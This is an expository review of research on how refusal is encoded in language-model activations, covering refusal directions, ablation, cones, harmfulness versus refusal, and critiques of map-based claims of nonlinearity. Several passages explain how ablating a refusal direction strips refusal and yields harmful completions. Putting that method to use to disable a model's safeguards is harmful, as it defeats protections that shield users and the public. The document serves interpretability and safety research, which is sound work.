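# Nonlinear structure of refusal in language models, and steering by rotation

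## Refusal directions and the meanings of "nonlinear"

Refusal is the behaviour in which a chat model declines a request, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Developers train for it by showing the model harmful prompts paired with refusals. Work published in 2024 found that, in many openly available models, one fixed direction among the numbers a model computes while producing a reply strongly affects whether it refuses. Later studies dispute how complete that account is. Some report that the structure behind refusal is nonlinear, and some rotate these numbers instead of shifting them along a direction. "Nonlinear" covers at least six different claims in these papers, and evidence for one often has no bearing on the others.

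### Activations, addition and ablation

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and every layer adds its own contribution to that vector. This running sum is the residual stream. An activation, written h below, is the vector for one token at one layer. It has a length (its norm) and a direction. The attention part of each layer moves information between tokens, so the activation of a late token can carry information about everything before it. Chat models use a template around each request, and the template's closing tokens mark where the reply begins. Most studies of refusal measure the activations at these closing tokens, just before the model produces its first word.

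To find a refusal direction, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless prompts and average the activations for each set at the same layer and token position. If μ is the harmful average and ν the harmless one, the difference in means is r = μ − ν. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector d.

Addition tests whether more of the direction d is enough to cause a refusal. It replaces h with h + αd, where α sets the strength and a negative α subtracts, so every activation moves the same distance in the same direction. Ablation tests whether the model can still refuse without d. It replaces h with h − d(d·h), which removes the component of h along d and leaves the other directions unchanged. Since d·d = 1, the new activation has a dot product of zero with d. Activations therefore move by different amounts, but all end on the hyperplane at right angles to d. Ablation also shortens the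 activation, reducing its squared norm by (d·h)².

### The single-direction result

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied both operations to 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to get one candidate vector for each combination of layer and closing template token. They kept the candidate that worked best on 32 further prompts of each kind. Ablating it had to lower refusal of harmful prompts and adding it had to raise refusal of harmless ones, with as little other change in behaviour as possible. The chosen vector is called a refusal direction because of these effects, since the averaging only supplies candidates.

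The main test used 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark and 100 harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and hardly any of the harmless ones. Ablating d at every layer and token reduced refusal of the harmful instructions. Adding r at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for three health benefits of yoga.

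Ablation had little effect on general ability. For the largest model in each family, scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (tests of knowledge, science questions and school mathematics) changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That test includes questions on misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

On a second benchmark, HarmBench, a classifier judged 78–84% of the completions of three Qwen models harmful after ablation. For three Llama 2 models, the share was 4–23% with their default system prompt, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content, and 61–80% without it. Arditi and colleagues suspect that ablation disables the trained refusal but leaves the model able to follow a written instruction to decline. They also call the work an existence proof of a direction with these effects in each model,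 and say their method of extracting it is probably not the best.

### How the claim has fared

"Single" can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, which the experiments support, or that no other direction controls it, which they did not test. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested the second claim in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, using models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and found other directions that control refusal. Instead of averaging activations, they optimised vectors directly for their effect on refusal, and they also searched for cones of such vectors. A cone here is the set of all sums λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ in which the b's are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. In every model tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose members control refusal. However, the weakest members lose much of their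 effect as dimensions are added, and this happens sooner in smaller models.

Orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent. Ablating one leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but Wollschläger and colleagues found that it weakened the other in later layers, because the computation between layers is nonlinear and mixes the two. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction (a measure of how closely they align) unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition to a good approximation and still affected refusal, though each had a weaker effect than the one found before it. The researchers optimised all of these directions towards the same target replies, so they may have missed mechanisms that those replies do not involve.

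In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that differed in the reason for refusing. The sets covered crime and hate speech, but also incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal. Yet in each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, adding any of the directions had much the same effect, increasing refusal of harmful and benign prompts together. The style of the refusal differed, ranging from moral objection to terse confusion.

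The similarity between directions deserves somewhat less weight because the headline figures come from steering strengths at which the models refuse almost everything, where any two working directions would look alike. Ablation distinguished the categories better. Removing the safety direction left a refusal rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported requests, so those refusals also depend on something else. These results suggest that refusal has several internal components, but that adding any of these directions has nearly the same effect.

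Much of refusal may gather in one direction because refusals in the training data repeat the same opening words. Labunets (2026) gives this explanation in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. He measures concentration by stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which is close to 1 when the rows line up along one axis. For the matrix of target first tokens, stable rank equals one divided by the share of the most common opening, so it is 1 if every refusal begins the same way and 4 if four openings are equally common. Labunets argues that the training updates, and then the activations, inherit this concentration. In OLMo 2 1B, more varied openings went with higher stable rank and a weaker effect from ablating one direction. This result comes from one small model and may not hold for others, but it suggests that the single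 direction is partly a product of how developers have worded refusals.

The claim has done less well on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. An ordinary chat model has to settle on refusal by the time its reply begins, whereas a reasoning model can settle on it anywhere along the chain. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five chains for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers for each chain, in four open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Fixing the chain removed much of the variation in whether the model refused, so the prompt alone had not decided the matter. They then took a difference in means between prompts the models consistently refused and prompts they consistently answered, and ablated it. Harmful compliance rose in all four models, less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on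 benign reasoning benchmarks typically dropped by 5–30% in relative terms. (A relative loss of 10% takes a score of 80 to 72.)

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal in these models is harder to separate from general ability by one linear direction. That reading is reasonable, but a larger loss of ability after ablation does not by itself imply a curved encoding. The comparison spans two papers with different prompts and graders, and a long chain of thought gives a small disturbance many more tokens in which to do damage.

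### Six claims under one word

In papers on refusal, "nonlinear" may mean that refusal uses several dimensions, that the boundary between the classes is curved, that the activations lie on a curved surface, that the refusal direction changes from layer to layer, that equal steps produce unequal changes in behaviour, or that the intervention is a nonlinear map.

The cones and the 11 categories support the claim that refusal has several dimensions. This structure is still linear in the mathematical sense, because a five-dimensional cone sits inside a flat five-dimensional subspace, which is as linear as a line. Showing that refusal has several dimensions requires at least two directions that each change refusal, with the effect of one surviving the removal of the other. Counting principal components, the axes along which the activations vary most, is weaker evidence. *Over-Refusal and Representation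 Subspaces* (2026) reports that refusals of harmless prompts need substantially more components to reach 80% of the variance than refusals of harmful ones, but some components may track differences in the prompts' topic and wording. The count can also depend on whether directions are ablated or added. In experiments on Qwen 3 8B, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that adding the second-ranked direction induced some refusals and then quickly turned the output to nonsense, so directions that matter under ablation need not work under addition.

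The bent boundary and the curved surface are easy to confuse, but activations can lie on a curved surface without needing a bent boundary to separate them. Suppose that every activation has two coordinates and length one, so that all of them lie on a circle. Put three harmful prompts at angles of 0°, 30° and 60°, and three harmless ones at 120°, 150° and 180°. The averages are (0.79, 0.46) and (−0.79, 0.46), the difference in means is (1.58, 0), and d is (1, 0). The vertical line through the origin separates the classes without error. Ablation sets the first coordinate to zero, after which both classes occupy the same three points, (0, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0.87). This linear operation erases the entire difference between the classes, even though they lay on a curve, but it also moves all six points off the circle.

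Now suppose the harmless activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and the harmful ones fill a ring around it between radius 2 and radius 3. Both regions are flat, with no curved surface. No straight line separates the classes, but a circle of radius 1.5 does. Both averages are at the origin, so the difference in means is zero and gives no direction to add or ablate.

Showing that a boundary is curved requires a nonlinear classifier that beats a well-fitted linear one on prompts that neither was trained on. A difference in means that separates the classes poorly is not sufficient evidence, because it is not the best linear direction when activations vary more along some axes than others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example for refusals of factual questions rather than of harmful requests. The difference in means and the direction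 of a linear probe had a cosine similarity of only 0.46, compared with about 0.02 for unrelated directions in that 2,048-dimensional space.

Showing that refusal involves a curved surface takes more evidence. Activations would have to stay near a surface of lower dimension than the flat space it spans, and moving along the surface would have to change refusal in an orderly way that a straight cut across it does not. A two-dimensional map cannot establish this, because some mapping methods bend flat data. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) proposes that refusal is a manifold expressed by many closely related directions rather than a few orthogonal ones. A family of similar directions fits a flat cone as well as it fits this hypothesis.

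The refusal direction can change with depth even if the encoding at each layer is perfectly linear. The evidence for such a change is a low cosine between the directions of different layers, together with a test of whether a direction from one layer works at another. How well each direction steers at its own layer is ambiguous evidence. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) tested the difference in means from every layer of the models it studied, each at its own layer, and kept the one that steered best. The others may steer worse because refusal has a different direction at those layers, or because too little computation remains for the shift to take effect. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating several differences in means from different layers worked no better than ablating one, which suggests that those vectors belong largely to the same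 mechanism.

Behaviour can change unevenly even when the model's internal representation is linear. Suppose refusal depends only on z = d·h, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3z)). Moving z from −2 to −1 raises the chance of refusal by between 4 and 5 points, and moving it from −1 to 0 raises it by 45. Any mechanism that turns a score into a probability produces such a curve, so an uneven response is weak evidence about geometry. Wollschläger and colleagues require only that refusal rise steadily with α, which they call monotonic scaling. Showing that the response is uneven requires measuring refusal rates at many strengths and checking whether the text is still coherent, since a broken model can look like one that has stopped refusing. A reversal, in which adding more of the direction reduces refusal while the text stays fluent, would be more interesting than saturation.

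An intervention's formula shows whether it is a nonlinear map. A map f is linear when f(ah + bk) = af(h) + bf(k) for all activations h and k and all numbers a and b. Ablation is linear, and addition is linear apart from a constant shift. Rotation by a fixed angle in a fixed plane is also linear, although it moves points along arcs. The map becomes nonlinear when, for instance, a rule steers some activations and leaves others unchanged. Success with a rotation or a nonlinear map reveals little about the encoding unless a plain shift, tuned with equal care, does worse. On the circle above, a rotation by 120° moves the harmful points exactly onto the harmless ones, even though the boundary between the classes is a straight line.

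### Harmfulness is not refusal

Most of these measurements use prompts sorted into harmful and harmless. Models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so a direction or cluster that separates the two sets may reflect either the prompt's content or whether the model is about to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated these two factors in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B by using harmful prompts that the model accepts and harmless prompts that it refuses.

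Zhao and colleagues compared two token positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template that follows it. Both come at or after the end of the request, so both can carry information about all of it. The template tokens seemed important because omitting them lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 15 to 37 percentage points. At each position and layer, the researchers computed the centres of two clusters, refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless prompts. They then used cosine similarity to measure which centre was closer to the accepted harmful prompts and the refused harmless prompts. At the last instruction token, accepted harmful prompts fell mostly with the harmful cluster and refused harmless prompts with the harmless one. At the last template token the grouping reversed, following whether the model refused the prompt, though in Llama 2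 the reversal appeared only in later layers.

A difference in means at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, and one at the second gives a refusal direction. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction produced a refusal rate of 94% at its best layer, and adding the refusal direction produced a rate of 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models. A low cosine similarity between vectors taken from different tokens could partly reflect the tokens themselves, so the stronger evidence that the directions differ comes from a test in which they predict opposite answers.

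In that test, Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction, the correct answer is "No", which also resembles a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped the answer towards "Certainly", as expected if the model now treated the instruction as harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left "No" in place. For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The refusal direction therefore affects the form of the reply more than the model's assessment of the request. The sorting of individual prompts into clusters is less certain, because the cut-off of zero on the cosine score was a default and Zhao and colleagues expect the clusters to overlap.

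They also report that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk while refusal directions stay similar. This seems to conflict with the spread of refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found. The discrepancy is probably partly due to scope, because Joad and colleagues included refusals unrelated to harm, and their safety categories did group together. But they defined their directions by the kind of prompt, and they acknowledge that features tied to the input may already be present at earlier tokens.

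The same ambiguity applies to any study that labels activations by prompt type. Arditi and colleagues also averaged activations by prompt type, but they took them at the closing template tokens and chose the vector by its effect on refusal, so "refusal direction" is a fair name for it. Yamaguchi and colleagues sorted prompts by what the models did, although the prompts a model consistently refuses are probably also the more harmful ones. A map or a classifier does not by itself include a check on behaviour. If it uses only harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, a clean separation at the last template token may show only that the model was about to refuse one set and answer the other.

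## What maps of the activations show, layer by layer

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, argue from maps of activations that refusal is nonlinear. They mapped six small models' activations on harmful and harmless prompts, using one linear method (PCA) and two nonlinear ones (t-SNE and UMAP). The two sets of prompts separated more cleanly on the nonlinear maps. Whether their conclusion follows depends on how each method makes its map and what their separation score measures.

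### How the three methods draw a map

PCA subtracts the average activation and finds the direction along which the activations vary most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. A two-dimensional map keeps only the first two coordinates. Because this projection is linear, if a straight line separates two groups on the map, a hyperplane separates them in the full space. But groups that overlap on the map may still be separable in the full space. PCA ignores the class labels, so if the classes differ along a direction with little variance, the map may leave that difference out.

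t-SNE works from neighbourhoods. For each point i, it gives every other point j a weight proportional to exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖²/2σᵢ²), scaled so that the weights sum to one. The width σᵢ adapts to the local density, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. (That number is a setting called perplexity, which here has nothing to do with how improbable a text is.) On the map, the weight between two points is proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). The algorithm moves the map's points until the two sets of weights agree as closely as it can make them.

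UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph, then lays the graph out in two dimensions, pulling linked points together and pushing unlinked ones apart. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP all work without labels. If harmful and harmless prompts land in different clusters, most prompts probably have neighbours of their own class in the full space. The width of the gap between the clusters is much less informative about the activations.

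### The generalized discrimination value

Hildebrandt and colleagues scored each map with the generalized discrimination value (GDV). The calculation first rescales every coordinate to s = (x − m)/2σ, where m is the coordinate's mean over all points and σ its standard deviation. For two classes A and B on a map with D dimensions, the score is

GDV = (1/√D) · [(d_A + d_B)/2 − d_AB]

where d_A and d_B are the mean distances between points of the same class and d_AB is the mean distance between points of different classes. Completely overlapping classes score about 0, and a score of −1 indicates very strong separation.

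Suppose two classes lie on a line at {0, 1} and {3, 4}. The standard deviation is 1.58, so rescaling divides every distance by 3.16. The distance within each class is 1 and the mean distance between the classes is 3, which gives a GDV of (1 − 3)/3.16 = −0.63. If the points move to {0, 0.2} and {3.8, 4}, the standard deviation becomes 1.90 and the GDV becomes (0.2 − 3.8)/3.81 = −0.95. The score improves because each class shrinks, but the boundary between them is no simpler, since a single threshold at 2 separates the classes perfectly in both cases.

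The score can also be poor when the boundary really is nonlinear. If one class lies at −2 and 2 and the other at −0.5 and 0.5, a classifier needs two thresholds to separate them. The mean distance within classes is 2.5, the mean distance between them is 2, and the GDV is +0.17, which is worse than the score for complete overlap.

### Separation in six small models

The six models have up to about 3 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families. Hildebrandt and colleagues ran each one on equal numbers of harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from LLM Attacks, a dataset designed for attacking aligned models. They recorded activations at the last token, after the attention part of each layer and again after the multilayer perceptron. The table gives the best GDV for each method, with the layer in brackets.

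| Model | Layers | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | −0.45 (12) | −0.62 (9) | −0.69 (16) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | −0.51 (24) | −0.60 (11) | −0.80 (15) |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 24 | −0.46 (1) | −0.73 (5) | −0.87 (5) |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 28 | −0.44 (4) | −0.71 (2) | −0.89 (18) |
| Bloom 560M | 24 | −0.41 (5) | −0.60 (23) | −0.65 (22) |
| Bloom 3B | 30 | −0.40 (6) | −0.63 (28) | −0.66 (25) |

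Hildebrandt and colleagues describe a different layer pattern for each model family, based mainly on the PCA maps. In Qwen2, harmful and harmless prompts separate within the first few layers. After that, the distance between the two classes stays steady while the harmful prompts cluster more tightly, and the difference between the classes increasingly lines up with the first principal component. In Bloom, the separation also peaks fairly early, at layer 5 or 6, but then each class spreads out and the distance between them shrinks. In Llama, the classes start out mixed and separate gradually. By the late layers of the 3B model, the harmful prompts form a compact cluster while the harmless ones are widely spread.

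The peaks in Qwen2 (at 4% and 14% of total depth) and Bloom (at about 20%) are fairly close, so these two families differ more clearly in the layers after the peaks. The classes stay more mixed in the smaller Llama model, which Hildebrandt and colleagues link to its smaller number of dimensions. That explanation is doubtful, because the Llama model has 2,048 dimensions and Qwen2 0.5B reaches almost the same PCA score with 896.

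Separation often peaks at a different layer in the nonlinear maps than in PCA. In Bloom 3B, it is best at layer 6 with PCA and at layer 25 with UMAP. In Llama 3.2 3B, it is best at layer 24 with PCA and at layer 15 with UMAP. Any statement about where refusal emerges in these models therefore depends on the method used.

Early separation may also have little to do with refusal. At layer 1, information from the rest of the prompt has reached the last token through only one round of attention, so a map at that depth probably reflects vocabulary. *SOM Directions are Better than One* chose layers by how strongly their directions affected refusal, and these layers were typically in the middle of the network. This was also true for Qwen models, though they were from generations other than Qwen2.

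At layer 11 of Qwen2 1.5B, the harmful prompts split into several clusters, and UMAP maps of Bloom show clusters among the harmless prompts. Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that the harmful clusters may reflect finer features of harmful requests, but they do not identify what the prompts in each cluster have in common. Topic is an obvious candidate, because prompts about fraud and prompts about weapons would probably form separate clusters in any layer that encodes subject matter, even if the model refuses both by the same mechanism.

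### Why tighter clusters do not imply a nonlinear encoding

UMAP scored best and PCA worst in all six models, so Hildebrandt and colleagues infer that refusal is nonlinear. However, t-SNE can produce tight clusters from data that are barely clustered. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) trace this to the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. The factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²) then appears in every weight of point i and cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one.

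Suppose points in the same class are at squared distance 1 and points in different classes are at squared distance 4, so points in different classes are twice as far apart. Adding 100 to both squared distances gives 101 and 104, or distances of 10.05 and 10.20. The distances now differ by only 1.5%, but t-SNE produces the same map.

Bergam and colleagues prove that one perfectly clustered t-SNE map, with a silhouette score of 1, can come from two-class datasets with any score between 0 and 1. The silhouette score of a point is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the mean distance to its own cluster and b is the mean distance to the nearest other cluster. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better separation. Their construction keeps the order of the distances, so near neighbours remain near neighbours. The groups are real in that limited sense, but the gap on the map does not show how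 far apart they are in the data.

Activations are likely to be affected, because independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the distances between points became almost uniform, while the t-SNE map looked much the same. They note that this property may help filter out noise. But two Gaussian clouds of the same shape are a standard linear case, since the best boundary between them is a hyperplane. t-SNE can therefore score far better than PCA on data with no nonlinear structure.

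The evidence on UMAP is less formal. In small tests by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP produced similar maps of a biological dataset and of an altered copy with much weaker clusters, though the clusters changed position. UMAP also involves randomness, and *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) gives examples in which runs with identical settings produce different artifacts. It also states that a dataset may have no artifact-free map.

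*All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, calls the distance between groups on a UMAP plot meaningless, but the GDV of a UMAP plot depends heavily on that distance. The guide also says that t-SNE usually shows less separation between groups than UMAP. Hildebrandt and colleagues found this same difference in all six models, so it probably comes more from the methods than from refusal.

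The GDV also puts PCA at a disadvantage unrelated to curvature, because it gives every axis of a map equal weight. For example, a two-dimensional map with many points could separate the classes perfectly on its first axis, with harmful prompts at 1 and harmless ones at −1, while its second axis carries something unrelated, with half of each class at 1 and half at −1. After rescaling, the mean distance within a class is 0.5 and the mean distance between classes is (1 + √2)/2, or 1.21. The GDV is then (0.5 − 1.21)/√2 = −0.5. The published PCA scores run from −0.40 to −0.51, so on maps with two axes they would be compatible with nearly perfect linear separation.

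The comparison also mixes layers, because Hildebrandt and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each method. In Qwen2 1.5B, the PCA score of −0.44 comes from layer 4 and the UMAP score of −0.89 from layer 18, so the two numbers describe different activations. With two recordings in each of 28 layers, each method's score is the best of 56, which favours methods whose output varies at random.

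Hildebrandt and colleagues also labelled prompts by dataset and reported no refusal rates, so their clusters may reflect harmfulness instead of refusal. The two datasets differ in topic and style, and either difference could produce clusters. A better test would use prompts matched in topic and wording, sort them by whether the model refused, and compare methods at the same layer.

### Separation in the full activation space

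*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* meets some of these conditions. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis with ordinary, sensitive or harmful text inside them, and sorted the prompts by whether the model refused. They calculated silhouette scores in the full 4,096-dimensional space and used two-dimensional maps only as illustrations. The activations clustered most strongly by task, with a silhouette score that peaked at 0.45 in layer 12. The score for separating refused from answered prompts within a task peaked in a later layer, at 0.17.

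Refused harmless prompts sat inside the cluster for their task, close to the answered ones. On a map coloured only by refusal, they would appear scattered over several clusters. This could look like a complicated nonlinear arrangement even if refusal were a small shift in a straight line within each cluster. The smaller clusters in Qwen2 may have a similar origin.

Refusals of harmless prompts take more principal components to describe than refusals of harmful ones, and this gap lasts through the middle layers. The leading component also accounts for more of the variance in refusals of harmful prompts. The main set of five tasks produced only 48 refusals of harmless prompts, all from translation and sentiment analysis, so their component count cannot exceed 47. Sample size does not explain the gap, because a larger sample tends to raise the count and there were more refusals of harmful prompts.

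The size of the difference depends on the model. The researchers computed a refusal direction for each task and measured how much of the resulting set a single direction could capture. In Llama 3.1 8B, it captured 79.7% for harmful prompts and 46.9% for harmless ones. The figures were 78.9% and 74.6% in Qwen2.5 7B, and 73.5% and 67.3% in Gemma 3 4B. The claim that refusals of harmless prompts occupy many more dimensions is therefore well supported only for Llama.

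The number of components in the activations can also differ from the number of directions needed to control behaviour. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest subspace that can both induce and suppress refusal, beyond which extra dimensions bring little improvement. They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. One dimension was enough for refusals that come from safety training, but five were not enough for refusals of harmless requests by a model instructed to refuse everything.

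That contrast may partly reflect how the subspaces were built. The safety directions came from harmful and harmless prompts, whereas the general ones came from refusing and compliant replies to the same question. In Qwen2.5 3B, removing three or more dimensions also began to make the text less coherent, so the results for larger subspaces are harder to interpret.

Harmful and harmless activations separate less clearly in other languages than in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated prompts into 13 languages and used silhouette scores to compare the separation in English and four other languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.39 in English and 0.20 to 0.29 in the other four, and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.31 in English and 0.23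 to 0.29 in the others. The prompts were machine-translated, so translation errors may account for some of the difference.

The difference in means pointed in nearly the same direction in every language. On the PCA maps, harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the refused harmful prompts and the harmless ones. The researchers then computed the direction from the average activation of refused harmful prompts to that of answered ones. Subtracting it from the activations of answered prompts restored refusal in nearly every case, while adding it to those of refused prompts removed refusal in 20–70% of cases. These results fit a mostly linear account, in which prompts in other languages don't lie as far along a shared direction.

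The Yoruba results show that separation is only loosely related to behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B answered 83% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, yet its silhouette score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22). The researchers explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster is poorly separated from the harmless prompts.

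### What would measure curvature

Activations can form tight, separate clusters on a flat plane or follow a bend without any gaps, so cluster separation doesn't measure curvature. Measuring curvature requires comparing the surface on which the activations lie with the flat space around it. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) defines the standard terms. The ambient dimension is that of the surrounding space, and the intrinsic dimension is that of the surface itself. For example, a circle drawn on paper has ambient dimension 2 and intrinsic dimension 1. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under a given measure of distance.

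One test for bending divides the distance between two points along the surface by the straight-line distance between them. On a flat surface without holes, the ratio is 1. On a circle of radius 1, two points 30° apart are separated by 0.524 along the arc and 0.518 in a straight line, a ratio of 1.01. For opposite points, the ratio is 3.14/2 = 1.57. Bending therefore has to be measured over longer distances, because it barely changes the ratio between close neighbours.

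*Curveball Steering* (2026) applies this test to language models, using 500 random pairs of activations for each of four concepts: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). It does not test refusal. The ratios consistently differed from 1, which the paper interprets as a rejection of linear geometry. But it measured the geodesics between compressed codes of the activations, using a distance measure learned from data, so part of the distortion may come from the learning.

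Straight-line distance can also mislead on flat data if the activations vary much more along some axes than others. *PersonaManifold* (2026), a study of the personas that models adopt, separates this effect from curvature by comparing how well several distance measures predict similarity of behaviour. Moving from straight-line distance to Mahalanobis distance, which rescales for unequal variance, tests for uneven spread. Moving on to Isomap, which measures distance through a network of near neighbours, tests for curvature. The maps of refusal include no such intermediate step, so they cannot be used to distinguish uneven spread from curvature.

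Curvature should also affect behaviour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests this on concepts that form a sequence, such as the days of the week. The paper reduces the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to 64 dimensions with PCA, averages them for each day, and fits a smooth curve through the averages. It fits a second curve to the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves correlate strongly, while straight-line distances between activations give a weaker correlation. Refusal has no such natural sequence, but researchers could order prompts by how often a model refuses them and run the same comparison.

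Another test measures the surface's curvature, or how quickly it turns. *CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of curvature for a curve, κ = dφ/ds, where φ is the angle of the tangent and s is the distance along the curve. On a circle of radius R, the tangent turns through 2π over a length of 2πR, so κ = 1/R. For a surface in activation space, one can fit a small plane to the neighbours of each activation and measure the angle between planes at nearby points. If the surface is flat, this angle is zero everywhere.

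*N-GLARE* (2025), a method for evaluating model safety, fits one fixed PCA subspace to activations from benign conditions and measures how sharply other activations turn away from it. A large angle means that the activations are leaving the benign region, but it doesn't show that their path is curved, because they could leave in a straight line. The subspace can't show curvature within the benign region either, because PCA always fits a flat subspace.

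Local intrinsic dimension describes how the number of neighbours grows with distance. If F(r) is the share of points within distance r of a given point, the dimension is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r goes to zero. When F(r) grows like rᵐ, this equals m, so it is 1 on a line and 2 on a plane. A low value suggests curvature only when it is below the number of principal components the data needs. A circle, for example, has local dimension 1 and needs two components. But several straight lines pointing in different directions, one for each topic or task, would produce the same gap without any bend.

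Safety researchers have used such measures mainly to detect dangerous prompts. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the dimension of the cloud formed by the tokens of one prompt. The estimate peaks in early to middle layers, and the way it changes across layers helps separate malicious prompts from benign ones. Yung and colleagues report detecting about 99% of adversarial prompts from curvature and local dimension, but they calculated both inside a small separate network trained to tell benign datasets apart. Neither result describes the surface on which a chat model's refusal activations lie, and published measurements of curvature for refusal itself are hard to find and may not exist.

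### Self-organizing maps and the manifold claim

*SOM Directions are Better than One* proposes that refusal occupies a low-dimensional manifold. It uses a self-organizing map (SOM), a grid of nodes that each hold a vector with the same number of dimensions as an activation. For each activation x drawn during training, the algorithm finds the nearest node, then updates every node's vector from w to w + αθ(x − w). α sets the step size, and θ is largest for the nearest node and falls off with distance on the grid. Neighbouring nodes therefore end up covering neighbouring regions of the data. With a single node, the vector settles close to the mean, so the ordinary difference in means is a special case of this method.

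The researchers trained grids of 16 nodes on the activations of 4,000 harmful prompts. Subtracting the average harmless activation from each node gave 16 candidate directions per model. In all eight models tested, removing several of these directions together reduced refusal more than removing the single difference-in-means direction.

That result supports the view that refusal has more than one dimension, but the evidence for a manifold is weaker. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot observe a refusal manifold directly, so they use the activations of harmful prompts as a stand-in. Their main evidence is that the nodes spread over the dense regions of the data in three-dimensional PCA plots, and that many of the directions are moderately or strongly aligned with one another. But a self-organizing map spreads its nodes over any cloud of points, flat or curved, so the spread doesn't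 show that the data is curved.

The directions are also aligned largely because of the method, since they all start from the same harmless average. In Llama 2 7B, harmful activations lie on average 5.85 from their own centre, which lies 8.82 from the harmless centre. If two nodes are each displaced by 5.85 from the harmful centre, at right angles to each other and to the line joining the centres, their directions have a cosine similarity of 8.82²/(8.82² + 5.85²), or 0.69. Real nodes are local averages and usually lie closer to the centre than individual prompts do, which raises the similarity further. A flat cloud of harmful prompts at this distance would therefore also produce closely related directions.

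## What linear and nonlinear probes can predict

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations, such as whether the model will refuse. It uses the whole activation, so it avoids the main weakness of UMAP maps, which show only two dimensions. A nonlinear probe that outperforms a linear one gives evidence that the boundary is curved, which the maps cannot do. But the comparison is easy to get wrong, because in thousands of dimensions a flat boundary can fit almost any small dataset, and a curved one has even more ways to fit noise.

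### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers record one activation h per prompt at a fixed layer and token, label each activation, and set some of the prompts aside for testing. The usual linear probe is logistic regression, which computes a score s = w·h + b and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts the vector w and the number b to make the correct labels of the training prompts as probable as possible. The decision boundary is the hyperplane where s = 0, and the probe direction is w, which is perpendicular to that hyperplane.

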